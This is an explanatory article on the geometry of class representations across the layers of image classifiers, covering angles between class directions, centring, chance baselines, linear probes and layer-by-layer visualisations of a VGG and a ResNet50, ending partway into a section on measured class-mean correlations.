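# How class representations change with depth in image classifiers

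## Layers, class directions and the angle between them

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as cat, truck or ankle boot. Most image classifiers today are deep neural networks, which pass the picture through a long series of numerical operations called layers. Training adjusts the numbers that govern these operations, called weights, until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and anyone with access to the network can read the list at any layer and study its geometry.

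The angle between class directions changes with depth. In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) plotted a trained network's representations of car and truck images at successive layers. In early layers, the direction in which the car images varied most was almost parallel to the corresponding direction for trucks. Some layers later, the two directions were nearly perpendicular, though the two groups of points still overlapped considerably. Such results are easy to misread because the angle depends on which direction is used to represent each class and on what the researcher subtracts from the data before measuring.

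### From a picture to a point

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, trained one network small enough to follow from input to output. It classifies MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in grey pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, so its input is a list of 784 brightness values. The first layer is a convolution. A filter, here a three-by-three grid of weights, slides across the picture, and at each position the network multiplies the nine pixel values underneath by the matching weights and adds up the products. Each of the layer's 32 filters produces a new, slightly smaller picture that is bright wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Each number in these new pictures is an activation, and the slot that holds it is a unit. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative activation with zero. Finally, pooling keeps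 only the largest value in each two-by-two block, which halves the width and the height.

The network repeats the sequence with 64 filters, which leaves 1,600 activations. A fully connected layer, in which every unit computes a weighted sum of all 1,600, reduces them to 128. The last step is a linear readout, which has 128 weights for each of the ten digits. It computes each digit's score by multiplying every activation by the corresponding weight and adding up the products. The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities, and the network outputs the digit with the highest probability. Larger classifiers follow the same plan. *OLÉ* (Lezama, Qiu and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical network as a run of convolutional or fully connected layers that ends in a "deep" feature vector, with a linear classifier on top.

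A picture's representation at a given layer is the vector of all that layer's activations. A vector of 128 numbers is a point in 128-dimensional space, and most layers have far more dimensions than that. In VGG-16, a standard network for colour photographs, the input has 150,528 numbers, the first pooling layer has 802,816, the fourth pooling layer has 100,352, and each of the last two layers before the readout has 4,096.

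When a network processes a labelled set of images, each layer represents every image as a point. The points from each class form a cloud, so K classes give K clouds. The axes mean something different at each layer, so it is meaningless to compare the cat cloud's position at one layer with its position at another. Researchers can instead measure the distances between clouds, their widths and the angles between them at each layer, and compare those measurements across layers.

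### Which direction stands for a class

The simplest summary of a cloud is its class mean, the average representation of all images of one class at one layer. Some papers call it the centroid or the manifold centre, and *Minimizing Chebyshev Prototype Risk Magically Mitigates the Perils of Overfitting* (2024) calls it the class prototype. The arrow from the origin to the class mean gives a direction. To compare two arrows u and v, one computes the cosine of the angle between them:

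cosine = (u · v) / (length of u × length of v)

Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for orthogonal vectors and -1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes the shape of a cloud of points. It first subtracts the mean of the points, which centers the cloud on the origin. The first principal component is the line through the origin along which the points' projections have the largest variance. Each later component is the line of largest variance among those at right angles to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them (Kim and You, 2023, *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*).

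Hoyt and Owen considered three candidates for the direction of a class. The first is the class mean, scaled to length 1. The second is the leading direction of the uncentred class data, the unit vector that maximises the sum of squared projections. The third, which they use, is the class axis, the first principal component of the class data after subtracting the class mean. They warn that the class axis captures the main direction in which points vary within each class, "not differences in the per class means".

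A short identity shows how the candidates are related. For any unit direction θ,

average squared projection on θ = variance along θ + (class mean · θ)²

The uncentred direction maximises the left-hand side, while the class axis maximises only the variance term and the class mean maximises only the squared term. The uncentred direction is therefore a compromise between the other two, and the balance depends on the data. PCA users have a rule of thumb that the leading direction of uncentred data is roughly that of the mean, and Kim and You gave a condition under which it holds. Restated in variances, their condition guarantees a cosine of at least 0.9 between the two directions once the squared length of the mean is about 5.3 times the gap between the cloud's largest and smallest variances. With a shorter mean there is no such guarantee, and a reader cannot tell whether an angle between two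 uncentred directions reflects the clouds' positions or their shapes.

The sign of a class axis is arbitrary, because if θ is a first principal component, so is -θ. Hoyt and Owen choose the sign that makes the class mean project further along the axis than the mean of all the data does. Without such a rule, angles of 80 and 100 degrees between two axes would be equivalent.

The statement that two classes are orthogonal can therefore be true of their means but false of their axes, or the reverse. For example, suppose two thin clouds in a plane lie around the points (5, 0) and (0, 5), both stretched along the diagonal from lower left to upper right. Their class means are at right angles, but their class axes are parallel. If both clouds are instead centered on (5, 5), with one stretched horizontally and the other vertically, their axes are orthogonal but their means are identical, and the clouds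 pass through each other. The two measures are guaranteed to agree only if each cloud stretches along the line from the origin through its own mean.

### What centring does to the angle

The representations at a layer often share a large component across all images, which can make the angle between class means small even when the class-specific parts are orthogonal. Suppose each class mean is the sum of a shared offset of length 3 and a class-specific vector of length 1, and all these vectors are mutually orthogonal. The dot product of two class means is then 9, all of it from the offset, and each mean has squared length 9 + 1 = 10. Their cosine is therefore 9/10, an angle of about 26 degrees. With an offset of length r, the cosine is r²/(r² + 1), which approaches 1 as r grows.

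Centring means subtracting the average over all images. If the classes are of equal size, that average is the offset plus 1/K of the sum of the K class vectors. Each centred class mean is therefore the class's own unit vector minus 1/K of that sum. Its squared length is 1 - 1/K, and the dot product of any two centred class means is -1/K, so the cosine between them is -1/(K-1). Centring removes the offset, so its length no longer affects the angle. But the angle now exceeds 90 degrees, because centring subtracts 1/K of every other class's vector from each class mean.

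| Number of classes K | Cosine before centring | Cosine after centring | Angle after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | -1 | 180° |
| 3 | 0.9 | -0.5 | 120° |
| 10 | 0.9 | -0.111 | 96.4° |
| 100 | 0.9 | -0.010 | 90.6° |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | -0.001 | 90.06° |

With two classes of equal size, the centred means must point in opposite directions, whatever the network has learned. Three equally long vectors that sum to zero are 120 degrees apart, which *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) contrasts with the 90 degrees expected from random vectors. The excess over 90 degrees is negligible with a thousand classes but not with ten, the number in many standard data sets. Hoyt and Owen write that neural collapse, a late-training state in which each cloud shrinks towards its mean and the centred means become equally long and separated by equal angles,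 predicts an angle of "about 90 degrees". For their ten-class data, the predicted angle is 96.4 degrees. Ten centred means cannot all be at exactly 90 degrees to one another, because non-zero vectors that sum to zero cannot all be mutually orthogonal.

An average cosine of -1/(K-1) between class means is also weaker evidence of even spacing than it looks. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that K centred vectors of equal length have exactly this average "for any configuration whatsoever". Centred vectors sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero. When that square is expanded, the dot products between different vectors must cancel the K squared lengths. For example, if four classes have centred means a, a, -a and -a, two of the six pairs have cosine 1 and four have cosine -1, so the average is -1/3. Four means at the corners of a regular tetrahedron have the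 same average, but every pair has cosine -1/3. The individual cosines are needed to distinguish this arrangement from the first, in which two pairs of class means coincide. The result invalidated claims in an earlier version of the paper, which studies language models, but the proof also applies to image classifiers.

*Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports that the average cosine between the centres of clusters of image features from DINOv2, a vision network, was 0.298 before centring and -0.001 after. In the formula above, 0.298 corresponds to a shared offset about two thirds as long as the part specific to each cluster. An algorithm found these clusters without using class labels, so the number is only a rough indication for class means.

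After a ReLU, a shared offset is close to unavoidable. No activation is negative, so every representation lies in what Lezama and colleagues call the positive orthant, where all coordinates are zero or more. Class means are averages of these points, so they lie there too. The dot product of two class means therefore cannot be negative, which keeps their cosine at 0 or above and the angle between them at 90 degrees or below. The angle reaches 90 degrees only if no unit is active for images of both classes. Even unrelated vectors can be much closer than that. For example, two long vectors of independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine near 0.75, or an angle of about 41 degrees, because the average product of two entries is 1/4 and the average square is 1/3.

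Class means can be more than 90 degrees apart only after centring, or at a layer that allows negative values, such as the readout scores. This restriction does not apply to class axes, which describe differences between points and so can have entries of either sign. Centring does not change class axes either, because computing them already removes the class mean. If the cosine between uncentred class means falls with depth, the class-specific parts may be turning away from each other, or the shared offset may be shrinking relative to them.

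### The chance baseline

Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are usually nearly orthogonal. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) showed in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the angle θ between two random directions in d dimensions has a probability density exactly proportional to (sin θ)^(d - 2). Every angle is equally likely in a plane, where d = 2, and the distribution concentrates around 90 degrees as d grows.

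The cosine of the angle between two independent random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. If we rotate the coordinate system so that one of the two unit vectors points along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the other vector. That coordinate is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its mean is 0. The squares of the vector's coordinates add up to 1, and all d coordinates have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. For d = 512, a common size for the last layer before the readout, the standard deviation is 0.044, or about 2.5 degrees from a right angle. For d = 65,536, the output size of a convolution with 64 filters on a 32 by 32 pixel image, it is 0.004.

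A cosine of 0.9 between two centred class means, or between two class axes, in an early layer of that size would be more than 200 standard deviations from zero, so it must have a cause other than chance. For class axes, one possible cause is variation that is unrelated to the label and affects all classes alike. Ansuini and colleagues built an extreme case by adding a random brightness shift to each MNIST picture. The shift was the same for all pixels within a picture and large compared with the digit itself, so it stretched the whole data set along the direction in which all pixels brighten together. Each of the ten digit classes must then vary most along that direction, which makes the ten class axes in the input nearly parallel, although the shapes of the digits have not changed. The network still learned to classify about 98 per cent of the pictures correctly. Natural photographs contain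 milder forms of this shared variation in their gradients of luminance and contrast.

A small cosine in a late layer is much weaker evidence. A value of 0.03 is typical of two random directions in 512 dimensions. Lezama and colleagues point out that the readout's weight vectors for different classes are, with high probability, orthogonal at random initialisation. The number of classes also matters, because some pairs will look similar by chance when there are many to compare. Ten classes make 45 pairs, while a thousand make 499,500. By the limit laws of Cai and colleagues, the closest pair among 1,000 random directions in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.2, so finding that value for the most similar pair among a thousand classes is not evidence that the network learned to place them close together.

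### How many dimensions the data fill

All of these figures take d to be the number of units, which assumes that the data spread evenly over the whole space. They do not. If most of the variance lies along a few directions, then random vectors with the same variances will share those directions, and their cosines will be larger. The quantity that replaces d is roughly the participation ratio, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe as a soft count of the dimensions in use:

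participation ratio = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

The participation ratio is exactly 20 when twenty eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. If two independent random vectors have these eigenvalues as their variances, their average squared dot product is the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the average squared length of each vector is the sum of the eigenvalues. The typical size of the cosine of the angle between them is therefore about one over the square root of the participation ratio.

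Estimates of this ratio are too low when the sample is small. Chun and colleagues find that the reciprocal of the naive estimate is approximately the sum of the reciprocals of the true value, the number of images and the number of units. With 500 images and 4,096 units, the naive estimate for a true value of 200 would be about 138, and the baseline would look wider than it is.

An older line of work instead measures intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates needed to locate a point within a cloud. Ansuini and colleagues estimated it in 2019 with TwoNN, a method that compares each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, half the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The ratios can therefore be used to estimate the dimension, but above about 20 the method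 underestimates it, so the larger values are best read as lower bounds.

Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimate rose and then fell with depth. In VGG and ResNet networks, two standard designs, it peaked at between 100 and 120, a fifth to two fifths of the way through the network. In the last layer before the readout, which had 512 to 4,096 units, it was between about 12 and 25. *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also reports expansion followed by reduction, in two networks trained on the smaller Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets.

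The formula for the chance baseline should use the number of linear dimensions, not these low intrinsic dimensions, because dot products depend on the linear dimensions. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1, since one number fixes a position on it, but it fills two linear dimensions. In the last layer of VGG-16 before the readout, the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension was about 18, but about 200 principal components were needed to describe 90 per cent of the variance. Using 200 in place of the layer's 4,096 units raises the standard deviation of a chance cosine from 0.016 to 0.07. The true standard deviation is probably higher still, because the participation ratio usually covers only 70 to 80 per cent of the variance and so tends to be lower than the 90 per cent count.

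In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) interpret this rise and fall differently. They prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot increase from one layer to the next, because the standard layers are Lipschitz maps, which never stretch the distance between two points by more than a fixed factor and so cannot raise the dimension of their input. The measured rise in the early layers must therefore reflect something other than an increase in intrinsic dimension. In language models and several kinds of vision network, they find that the measured rise closely follows an entropy computed from the eigenvalues. This entropy is high when variance spreads evenly over many linear directions and low when a few directions dominate.

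This does not fully match the 2019 data, in which the number of principal components had much the same profile in trained and untrained networks, while the TwoNN estimate rose and fell only in trained ones. An entropy-based measure and a 90 per cent cut-off weigh small eigenvalues differently, which may explain some of the mismatch.

If the entropy account is right, the chance baseline for cosines between class directions changes with depth. Over roughly the first third of a network, variance spreads over more directions, so the cosines would tend to shrink even if the network did nothing to separate the classes. Towards the output, variance concentrates again and chance cosines grow. A single small cosine there is still unremarkable, but a full set of pairs with cosines all closer to zero than the baseline would be hard to explain by chance.

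## Layer-by-layer pictures of classes in two trained networks

Hoyt and Owen plotted the classes of two trained classifiers at a total of 31 layers. Their plots are the most direct visual evidence that class directions start out nearly parallel and spread apart with depth. The plots also show that at some layers, the clouds of two rival classes (classes the network easily confuses) are more than 90 degrees apart. Many clouds in the later layers are long and thin rather than tight and round, as neural collapse would make them.

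### The two networks

The first network is a VGG, a plain chain of thirteen convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. It sorts the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10 into four mechanical classes (planes, cars, ships and trucks) and six animal classes. Hoyt and Owen took the network, already trained from random weights, from a public repository and read its representations after each of the fifteen layers. They number these layers from 2 to 60 because they also count smaller operations such as pooling. Layer 18 is the fifth of the fifteen, layer 30 the eighth and layer 56 the fourteenth. Layer 60 is the output, which gives a probability for each of the ten classes.

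The second network is a ResNet50, a residual network, in which each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to the block's input. It was pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs, then trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. Its layer numbers go up to 177, and the plots come from the outputs of its 16 blocks, at layers 17 to 173. On held-out pictures, the VGG is right about 94 per cent of the time and the ResNet50 about 92 per cent.

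### How separable the classes are at each layer

The linear probe is a simpler measurement than the plots that follow. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) defines a probe as a classifier that takes the representation h at one layer and computes softmax(Wh + b), as the network's final readout does. The researcher fits the weights W and offsets b to the labels and leaves the network unchanged. The fitting problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. A low error means that flat boundaries can separate the classes at that layer.

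In a chain of layers, a later layer cannot hold more information about the class than an earlier one, because it computes everything from the earlier one's output. This follows from the data processing inequality. If a later layer Z depends on the class X only through an earlier layer Y, the mutual information between X and Z is at most that between X and Y. Probe accuracy can still rise with depth, because a layer can rearrange information into a form that a linear classifier can use. In a ResNet-50 trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, Alain and Bengio found a probe error of 94 per cent after the first of the 16 blocks and 31 per cent after the last. The error rose only once between them, from 76 to 77 per cent.

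Some of that improvement may not come from learning. Alain and Bengio reduced each filter's output to a single number before probing, so the first probe had 256 inputs and the last had 2,048. They also probed a small MNIST network with untrained weights, and the test error still fell from 8 to 2 per cent, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

Hoyt and Owen fitted their probes to 10,000 randomly chosen training images. At layer 2 of the VGG, probe accuracy was far below that of the finished network. Accuracy on held-out images rose until layer 30 and then changed little, while accuracy on training images reached 100 per cent by layer 18. The training result is hard to interpret because a linear classifier with more features than images can usually reproduce any labels on the images it learned from, even random ones. At this depth, a standard VGG produces 16,384 features for a CIFAR-10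 picture (256 filters on an 8 by 8 grid), which exceeds the 10,000 images used in the fit.

The levelling-off on held-out images is more reliable, and another study found a close match. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a VGG-16 and a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and found that the probes first reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy at layer 7 in both. A layer with a poor probe score can still matter a great deal, though. Hoyt and Owen estimated that layer 2 contributes more to the VGG's final accuracy than any other layer.

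### From class axes to moving pictures

A probe reduces the geometry of the ten classes' point clouds to one number. To see the clouds themselves, Hoyt and Owen centre the data at each layer, compute the ten class axes and choose the sign of each axis so that its class mean is on the positive side. They then plot the classes on pairs of axes. On the car and truck axes, for example, an image with centred representation x has the coordinates x · θ(truck) and x · θ(car), whatever its class.

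Plots from different layers are comparable because an axis such as "the direction in which cars vary most" is defined the same way in every layer, even though the units of one layer have no counterpart in the next. The method also saves work, because ten class axes give a plane for each of the 45 pairs of classes, whereas principal components fitted to four classes must be refitted for a different four.

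These pair plots can distort angles because they draw the two axes at right angles even when the axes are not at right angles in the layer. Suppose the cosine between the car and truck axes is c, and each class forms a thin streak along its own axis. A car at distance t from the origin then has the value t on the car axis and ct on the truck axis, and a truck at the same distance has the reverse. The cosine between the two streaks on the page is therefore 2c/(1 + c²), which is further from zero than c.

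| True angle between the axes | Angle between the streaks on the page |
|---|---|
| 30° | 8° |
| 60° | 37° |
| 80° | 70° |
| 90° | 90° |
| 100° | 110° |
| 120° | 143° |

The early layers produce highly correlated scatter plots, which Hoyt and Owen attribute largely to the correlation between the axes. When the axes are close to perpendicular, the plot roughly doubles their deviation from a right angle, so they look more correlated than they are.

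The remedy is to replace the second axis with its component perpendicular to the first, θ(truck) - c θ(car), rescaled to length 1. A QR decomposition does this for all ten axes at once by writing the matrix Θ, whose columns are the class axes, as a product QR. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the same space as the class axes, and each column of R holds the coordinates of one class axis in terms of Q. The dot product of two columns of R equals the dot product of the two class axes, so R preserves every angle between them. Each image is then described by ten coordinates instead of thousands of activations.

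At the softmax output, the ten class axes span only nine dimensions. Each image's probabilities add up to one, so the entries of the difference between any two images' probability vectors add up to zero, and the axes all lie in the nine-dimensional space of such vectors.

Projecting points onto two perpendicular axes can shorten the distance between them but never lengthen it. Clouds of points that are separate in the picture are therefore also separate in the layer, but clouds that overlap in the picture may still be separate along a direction outside the plane.

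Changing the plane helps with this, and a tour does so with an animation that rotates smoothly from one plane to the next. The rotation follows the most direct path between the planes, which keeps the two plotting directions perpendicular and prevents the picture from spinning within its own plane (Lee, Cook and colleagues, 2021, *A Review of the State-of-the-Art on Tours for Dynamic Visualization*). In a grand tour, the target planes are random. Given enough time, it comes close to every possible view, but this takes a long time because even in ten dimensions, specifying a plane requires 16 numbers.

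Hoyt and Owen instead pick the planes by hand from pairs of class axes, which they call a guided tour. Their "mechanical tour" of the VGG goes from airplane and truck to car and truck, then to car and ship, and then to airplane and ship, so each plane shares one class with the next. Stanford University hosts the animations under the title *Animated Figures* (2021). Lee and colleagues reserve the term "guided tour" for tours in which an optimiser searches for planes that score well on some criterion, such as the separation between groups. *dtour* (2026), a paper on a newer program for such animations, uses the term for any fixed sequence of planes.

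### What t-SNE, principal components and the grand tour show instead

The best-known pictures of hidden layers come from t-SNE, an algorithm that draws each image as a point and places images near each other if they are close together at a given layer. Hoyt and Owen ran it on both networks. In the VGG, the points form a single mass at layers 14 and 18, begin to form groups by layer 30, and form ten separate clusters, each narrow and bent, at layer 60.

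Such plots have been a reliable rough guide to which images are neighbours. In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, Rauber, Fadel and colleagues (2017) measured what share of each point's six nearest neighbours in the plot belonged to the same class. For a fully connected network trained on photographs of house numbers, the share was 53 per cent at the first hidden layer and 67 per cent at the last. In their plot for CIFAR-10, a car that looked like a truck appeared in the middle of the truck cluster.

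t-SNE does not preserve directions, so it cannot show whether two class directions are parallel or orthogonal. It also preserves distances only loosely. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran it on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the plot showed them at about the same size. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that a reader cannot always infer from the plot how strongly the data are clustered, and that the plot cannot place a single point very far from all the others.

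t-SNE can also distort the shapes of clusters. Lee and colleagues show a t-SNE plot of ten-dimensional data with six round, well-separated clusters. A tour of the same data shows that four of the six are flattened ellipsoids, and that three of those four lie almost on top of one another. A t-SNE plot could easily fail to show the long, thin clouds of the VGG.

The result also depends on the random seed. Hoyt and Owen used the same seed at every layer and first reduced each layer to its 50 leading principal components (except the output, which has only ten dimensions), so that successive plots would have similar starting points. This makes the plots easier to compare, but it doesn't show what another seed would have produced. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) reports that clusters and outliers change from run to run on some data sets, and that on others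 the picture is extremely stable even though it reflects noise.

Contacts between clusters are probably the most reliable part of these pictures. Hoyt and Owen expect the relative positions of overlapping clusters to be more stable than those of isolated ones, and an example in *dtour* is consistent with this. In one layout of Fashion-MNIST, 96 pairs of short trousers formed a tight cluster that dissolved when the layout's settings changed, while bags shaped like boots stayed on the border between bags and footwear.

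Principal components of the whole data set avoid the randomness and preserve straight lines, but two components are too few to show all the differences between classes. If ten class means form a simplex arrangement, the differences between them spread equally over nine dimensions, so any two components capture only 2/9 (about 22 per cent) of the variance between classes. When Hoyt and Owen plotted the mechanical classes on the first two components of all ten classes, the clouds overlapped heavily. Components fitted to the four mechanical classes alone gave a clearer view, but the plane class still sat near the origin from layer 30 to layer 42. Four classes in a simplex arrangement fill three dimensions, so a class that points mainly along the third will look in a two-dimensional plot as if it had no direction of its own.

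In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) found the same problem at the softmax output, where the first two components were not much better than the third, so they animated random rotations of the data. They preferred linear views because in these a change in the data produces a matching change on the screen. For example, their MNIST network abruptly learned to recognise the digit 1 at epoch 14 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). This change is easy to see in a suitable linear view, whereas in t-SNE all the points moved.

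Li and colleagues' alignment of each layer with the next also explains how the angle between two class directions can change. Any linear layer is equivalent to a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular directions and another rotation. Rotations preserve angles, and added constants have no effect on class axes, so only unequal stretching and non-linear steps, such as the ReLU, can change the angle between two class axes. Using this alignment, Li and colleagues traced the split between shoes and all other Fashion-MNIST classes back to layer 5 of their network. The alignment assumes a simple chain of layers, so applying it to a residual network would take extra work. Class axes, which Hoyt and Owen recompute at every layer, do not have this restriction.

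### Cars and trucks in the VGG

Cars and trucks are the pair that Hoyt and Owen follow most closely.

| Layer | Car and truck axes | Car and truck clouds | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest layers | Roughly parallel | Strongly correlated on the two axes | Far below final at layer 2 |
| 18 | Nearly orthogonal | Heavy overlap | 100% on training images, still rising on held-out images |
| 30 | Typically orthogonal arms across the mechanical classes | Visible separation, trucks mostly positive on the car axis | Levels off on held-out images |
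| 46 and 50 | Nearly perpendicular | More than 90° apart, bending into each other, trucks negative on the car axis by layer 46 | Little further change |
| 56 | Nearly perpendicular | Bending into each other where they meet | Little further change |

The right angle at layer 18 would mean little by itself, given the chance baseline. The two axes start out parallel because of some shared variation, possibly in brightness or contrast, which no longer dominates both classes by layer 18. The two clouds still overlap at that layer, t-SNE shows a single mass, and held-out probe accuracy still has room to improve. For this pair, the axes became orthogonal several layers before the clouds separated.

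Between layers 30 and 46, trucks move from positive to negative values on the car axis. Some of this could be a side effect of centring. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so after centring, the ten class averages along any axis must add up to zero. If cars average +9 on their own axis, the other nine classes average -1, and in a perfect simplex arrangement each would be exactly -1. Centring could therefore explain a slightly negative value for trucks. But planes and ships stay near zero on both the car and truck axes at every layer, while trucks change sign, so the later layers affect trucks differently from the other mechanical classes.

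A flipped axis is also an unlikely explanation. In the early layers, if all classes vary mainly in brightness and their average brightness is almost equal, a tiny difference decides which way each axis points. By layer 30, the cars extend far along their own axis, so which way it points is no longer in doubt.

In the pair plots for layers 46 and 50, the angle between the two clouds appears to be more than 90 degrees. Such plots exaggerate any departure from a right angle, but Hoyt and Owen checked the angle in a tour frame with perpendicular axes, and it was still obtuse. They also describe the two class axes at these layers as nearly perpendicular. Both descriptions can be correct if the angle is only slightly more than 90 degrees, or if the direction in which each cloud lies differs from the direction in which it stretches. Without a measurement in degrees, we can't tell which explanation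 is right.

They report that angles well above 90 degrees are common in intermediate layers, "as if hard to separate classes are being treated as opposites". This is plausible because wider angles put classes further apart. Two points at distance L from the origin are 1.41L apart at a right angle, 1.73L apart at 120 degrees and 2L apart in opposite directions. A network can therefore move two hard-to-separate classes further apart by widening the angle between them beyond 90 degrees. It cannot do this for all pairs at once, because the average angle between ten centred means of equal length is only slightly more than 90 degrees.

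Probe accuracy on held-out images had almost stopped rising by layer 30, but that curve is too coarse to show whether the extra distance improves classification. Confusions between cars and trucks make up 45 of the VGG's 641 errors on 10,000 test images, so even if the late layers had halved them, overall accuracy would have changed by less than half a percentage point. Masarczyk and colleagues observed that in the layers after the plateau in their VGG-19, the spread within each class continues to shrink and the class centres continue to move further apart. The turn between cars and trucks fits that pattern.

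From layer 46 to layer 56, the two clouds also bend into each other where they meet. A class axis is a straight line, so it follows the long outer part of a cloud and misses the bend near the centre. Two axes can therefore be perpendicular even when the inner parts of the clouds merge, and the angle between the axes is least informative for images in those inner parts.

Cars and ships show a different mismatch between axes and positions. At layer 30, cars have distinctly negative values on the ship axis, but ships stay near zero on the car axis. If the points in each class lay along their own axis, starting from the origin, their values on the other class's axis would be proportional to the cosine of the angle between the two axes, which is the same for both classes. The imbalance means that at least one of the two clouds of points is offset from its own axis.

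### Comets instead of round clusters

In the VGG's later layers, each class forms an elongated cloud that points away from a core shared by all classes. Hoyt and Owen compare these clouds to comets. A tour through random planes at layer 56 shows ten comets but shows little of how they relate to each other. The mechanical tour shows these relationships more clearly. In the plane for trucks and airplanes, for instance, the two comets are at right angles.

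The angles between orthogonal comets roughly match neural collapse, but their shape does not. In full collapse, all images of a class would land on the same point. If they instead spread evenly along a line from the core to a tip at distance L, their mean would lie at L/2 and their standard deviation along the line would be about 0.29L, or 58 per cent of the distance from the core to the mean, which is far from collapsed. The training images also form comets, although their tails stop further from the core than those of held-out images, so the elongation is not just a failure on unfamiliar images.

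A straight comet with its core at the origin stretches along the line through its own mean, so its class axis and its centred class mean point the same way. In layers with clear comets, the angles between class axes therefore roughly match the angles between centred class means. The match is weaker for cars and trucks because of the bend between them.

The network's confidence in classifying an image also depends on the image's position along a comet. Because the readout is linear, equal steps outwards along a straight comet change the difference between two classes' scores by equal amounts. If the network classifies the far end of the comet correctly, the correct class's lead grows towards the tip. Near the core, where all ten classes meet, the lead is small.

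At layer 60, the softmax output, most of the mechanical images lie along the edges of a tetrahedron whose four corners represent complete confidence in plane, car, ship or truck. Li and colleagues explain that an output splitting its probability equally between two classes falls halfway between their corners. For images along the edges, the network therefore assigns nearly all the probability to one or two classes.

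The comets may meet less tightly at the core than they appear to. Lee and colleagues describe a piling effect, in which projecting high-dimensional data onto a plane concentrates the points near the centre, more strongly as the number of dimensions grows. In the plane of the car and truck axes at layer 30, the other eight classes nearly all sit around the origin because they have almost no extent in that plane, but each may stretch a long way in directions perpendicular to it. A car or truck that appears to lie in the core could also be far from it in those directions.

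### The ResNet50, and how far the comparison goes

The ResNet50 also develops comets, apparently earlier relative to its depth. Hoyt and Owen see arms for its training images by layer 49 of 177, a little over a quarter of the way through, when the bag and trouser classes are already well away from the centre. In the VGG, the arms become clear about halfway through, at around layer 30 of 60. The ResNet50's arms are also sharper and often reach more than 100 units from the origin, compared with at most 40 in the VGG.

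The lengths are not comparable between networks, because the scale of the activations is arbitrary and differs between them. The sharpness is more informative, because the ratio of length to width does not depend on scale.

The timing of class separation for the ResNet50 comes from a tour of classes that the network rarely confuses, such as trousers and ankle boots, while the timing for the VGG comes from the mechanical tour, which includes cars and trucks. Easy pairs probably separate earlier in any network, so part of the difference in timing may come from the choice of pairs.

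The rest could have several causes, because the two networks differ in architecture, data set and starting weights. Separating the three influences would take eight networks, one for each combination. Hoyt and Owen attribute one related difference to the ImageNet weights, which is that the ResNet50's probe accuracy does not rise steeply early on.

Results from Masarczyk and colleagues hint that the architecture is not what makes the arms appear early, though the results are for probe accuracy rather than visible arms. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-34 needed 20 of its 34 layers to reach 95 per cent of its final probe accuracy, while their VGG-19 needed 7 of 19. If residual networks tend to separate classes later relative to their depth, then pretraining or the simpler pictures of Fashion-MNIST are likelier explanations for the early arms.

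The ResNet50 also has cases that do not fit a steady progression towards orthogonality. At layer 141, late in the network, bags and sandals have no component along the axes of T-shirts, pullovers, shirts and coats, as expected of unrelated classes, but trousers, sneakers and ankle boots have fairly large positive components along them. Coats extend far along the ankle boot and trouser axes, although the network did not mistake any test-set coat for either. A shared direction in a late layer is evidently not a reliable sign that two classes are hard to tell apart. Bags form two comets that point in opposite directions at the same layer, so their class axis describes the difference between two kinds of bag at least as much as the difference between bags and everything else.

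The plots cover only one trained copy of each network, and the descriptions discuss only a few of the 45 pairs of classes in each. The angles were read off the plots, with no table of cosines and no comparison with untrained copies of the same networks. The evidence is weakest for the early layers, where the clouds are not yet comet-shaped. Parallel class axes in those layers show only that images of different classes vary in the same way, and the angles between the class means could have almost any value.

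## Measured correlations between class means at each layer

*Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks* (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020) reports measurements and controls that the class-axis plots lack, though mainly for class means rather than class axes. It found that the cosines between class means shrink with depth in trained networks but stay high in networks with random weights. The class means therefore spread apart because of training, not because of the architecture alone.

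### Fifty classes at a time

Cohen and colleagues studied AlexNet, an early design with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and the deeper VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They drew 50 of the thousand ImageNet classes at random and repeated the draw five times to see how much the results depended on the choice of classes. At each layer, they recorded the activations of 4,096 randomly chosen units, usually after the ReLU. Sampling the same number of units at each layer keeps the chance baseline from shifting with layer size.

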